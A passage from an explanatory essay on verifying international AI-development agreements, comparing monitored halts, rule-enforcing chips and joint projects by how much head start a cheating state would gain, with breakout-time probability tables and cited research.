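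Inspectors would also test perhaps one in every thousand finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, and the test caught every one it sampled, the chance of discovery would be 63%. With 5,000 it would be over 99%, but with 100 it would be less than 10%. The tests would therefore guard fairly well against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but would do little to stop someone from extracting a finished model, because one compromised device might be enough.

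A jointly run project is the easiest of the three to check. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, because members can normally see what a jointly run institution is doing. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as an example from an area that mattered to national security. But openness within the project would not prove that no member had a second project at home. If the members also promised to build powerful AI only together, they would still need registries, inspections and spies to look for hidden data centres.

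### The first defector's head start

An agreement is easier to keep if the first state to break it gains little before the others respond. The hardware paper compares agreements that only verify conduct with those in which chips enforce the rules, and argues that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions. The table compares what would happen if a state openly broke an agreement under each of the three designs.

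| Design | What the defector must do | What the others must do | What would give it a long head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored halt | Expel the inspectors and start training | Restart their own projects | The others have let their chips and skills decline |
| Rule-enforcing chips | Defeat the locks or build new chips | Lift the rules on their own chips | It has secretly learned to defeat the locks |
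| Joint project | Seize the shared system | Build a replacement | It hosts all the chips and the only copy of the model |

Chips that enforce the rules give a defector the smallest head start if their locks work. If the defector needs six months to defeat the locks and the other states notice after one, they have five months to unlock their own chips. But if the defector has secretly found a way to open every lock at once, it can train at full speed while the honest states' chips stay locked. The agreement would therefore need a procedure for quickly unlocking everyone's chips that no state could trigger with a false accusation.

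A monitored halt relies less on untested hardware. If inspectors report a violation within two weeks and the other states need a month to restart, the defector gains about six weeks. But the others would only have resumed development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A leading state that broke the halt might therefore recover a lead of about six months in addition to the six weeks.

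A joint project housed in one country is the most dangerous design, because the host could seize the world's most advanced system while its partners had nothing comparable. Dividing the chips and the model among several countries would reduce this risk, but it would slow the project and give thieves more places to attack.

### Breakout time

When a state cheats in secret, its rivals need time to discover the project and then to stop it. Suppose they have a 10% chance of discovering it in any month, and the project needs 12 months to produce a decisive gain. They have a 72% chance of discovering it before it finishes. But if they need six months to agree on a response and carry it out, they must discover it in the first six months, and the chance of that is 47%. If the project takes only six months, any discovery comes too late.

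The chance of catching the project in time is 1 − (1 − d)ᵇ⁻ʳ, where d is the monthly chance of discovery, and b and r are the breakout and response times in months.

| Breakout time | Response time | Caught in time, 10% monthly chance | Caught in time, 20% monthly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 72% | 93% |
| 12 months | 1 month | 69% | 91% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 47% | 74% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 41% | 67% |
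| 6 months | 6 months | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the chance of discovery helps a lot in most rows, but not when the response takes as long as the breakout. Rivals could therefore gain more by agreeing in advance on how to respond than by installing better sensors. The formula also uses the same chance of discovery for every month, whereas a real project might be easiest to hide early on, when it has few staff and uses little power.

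These differences could determine whether a state cheats. If it values success at 100 and being stopped at −50, it gains on average from cheating only when the chance of being stopped is below two-thirds. A 72% chance would deter such a state, but a 47% chance would not.

Better methods shorten the breakout time. If computing were the only constraint, a threefold gain in efficiency would cut a cheat's 12-month project to four months on the same chips. A single discovery can have a larger effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing required by a factor of about seven, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. A project also needs time for experiments and testing, so its breakout time would shrink less than these figures suggest.

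AI that could do AI research might remove much of that remaining delay. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for such systems range from 2028 to 2033. Harack and colleagues' five years of preparation, counted from 2025, would end in 2030, within that range. The tools for checking data-centre computing might therefore be ready just as breakout times became too short for them to help much. Given the steady growth in chips and efficiency, Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent a particular AI capability indefinitely. They think inspection should be used to give states time to prepare defences.

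States could lengthen the breakout time by limiting the equipment available to a cheater. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limiting the speed at which chips exchange data, which would make it harder to combine them for a large training run. Scher and colleagues discuss a more drastic step, dismantling existing AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. If breakout took ten years and a response took six months, even a 2% monthly chance of discovery would give other states about a 90% chance of catching a cheater in time. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose dismantling because people would also lose the use of today's AI systems.
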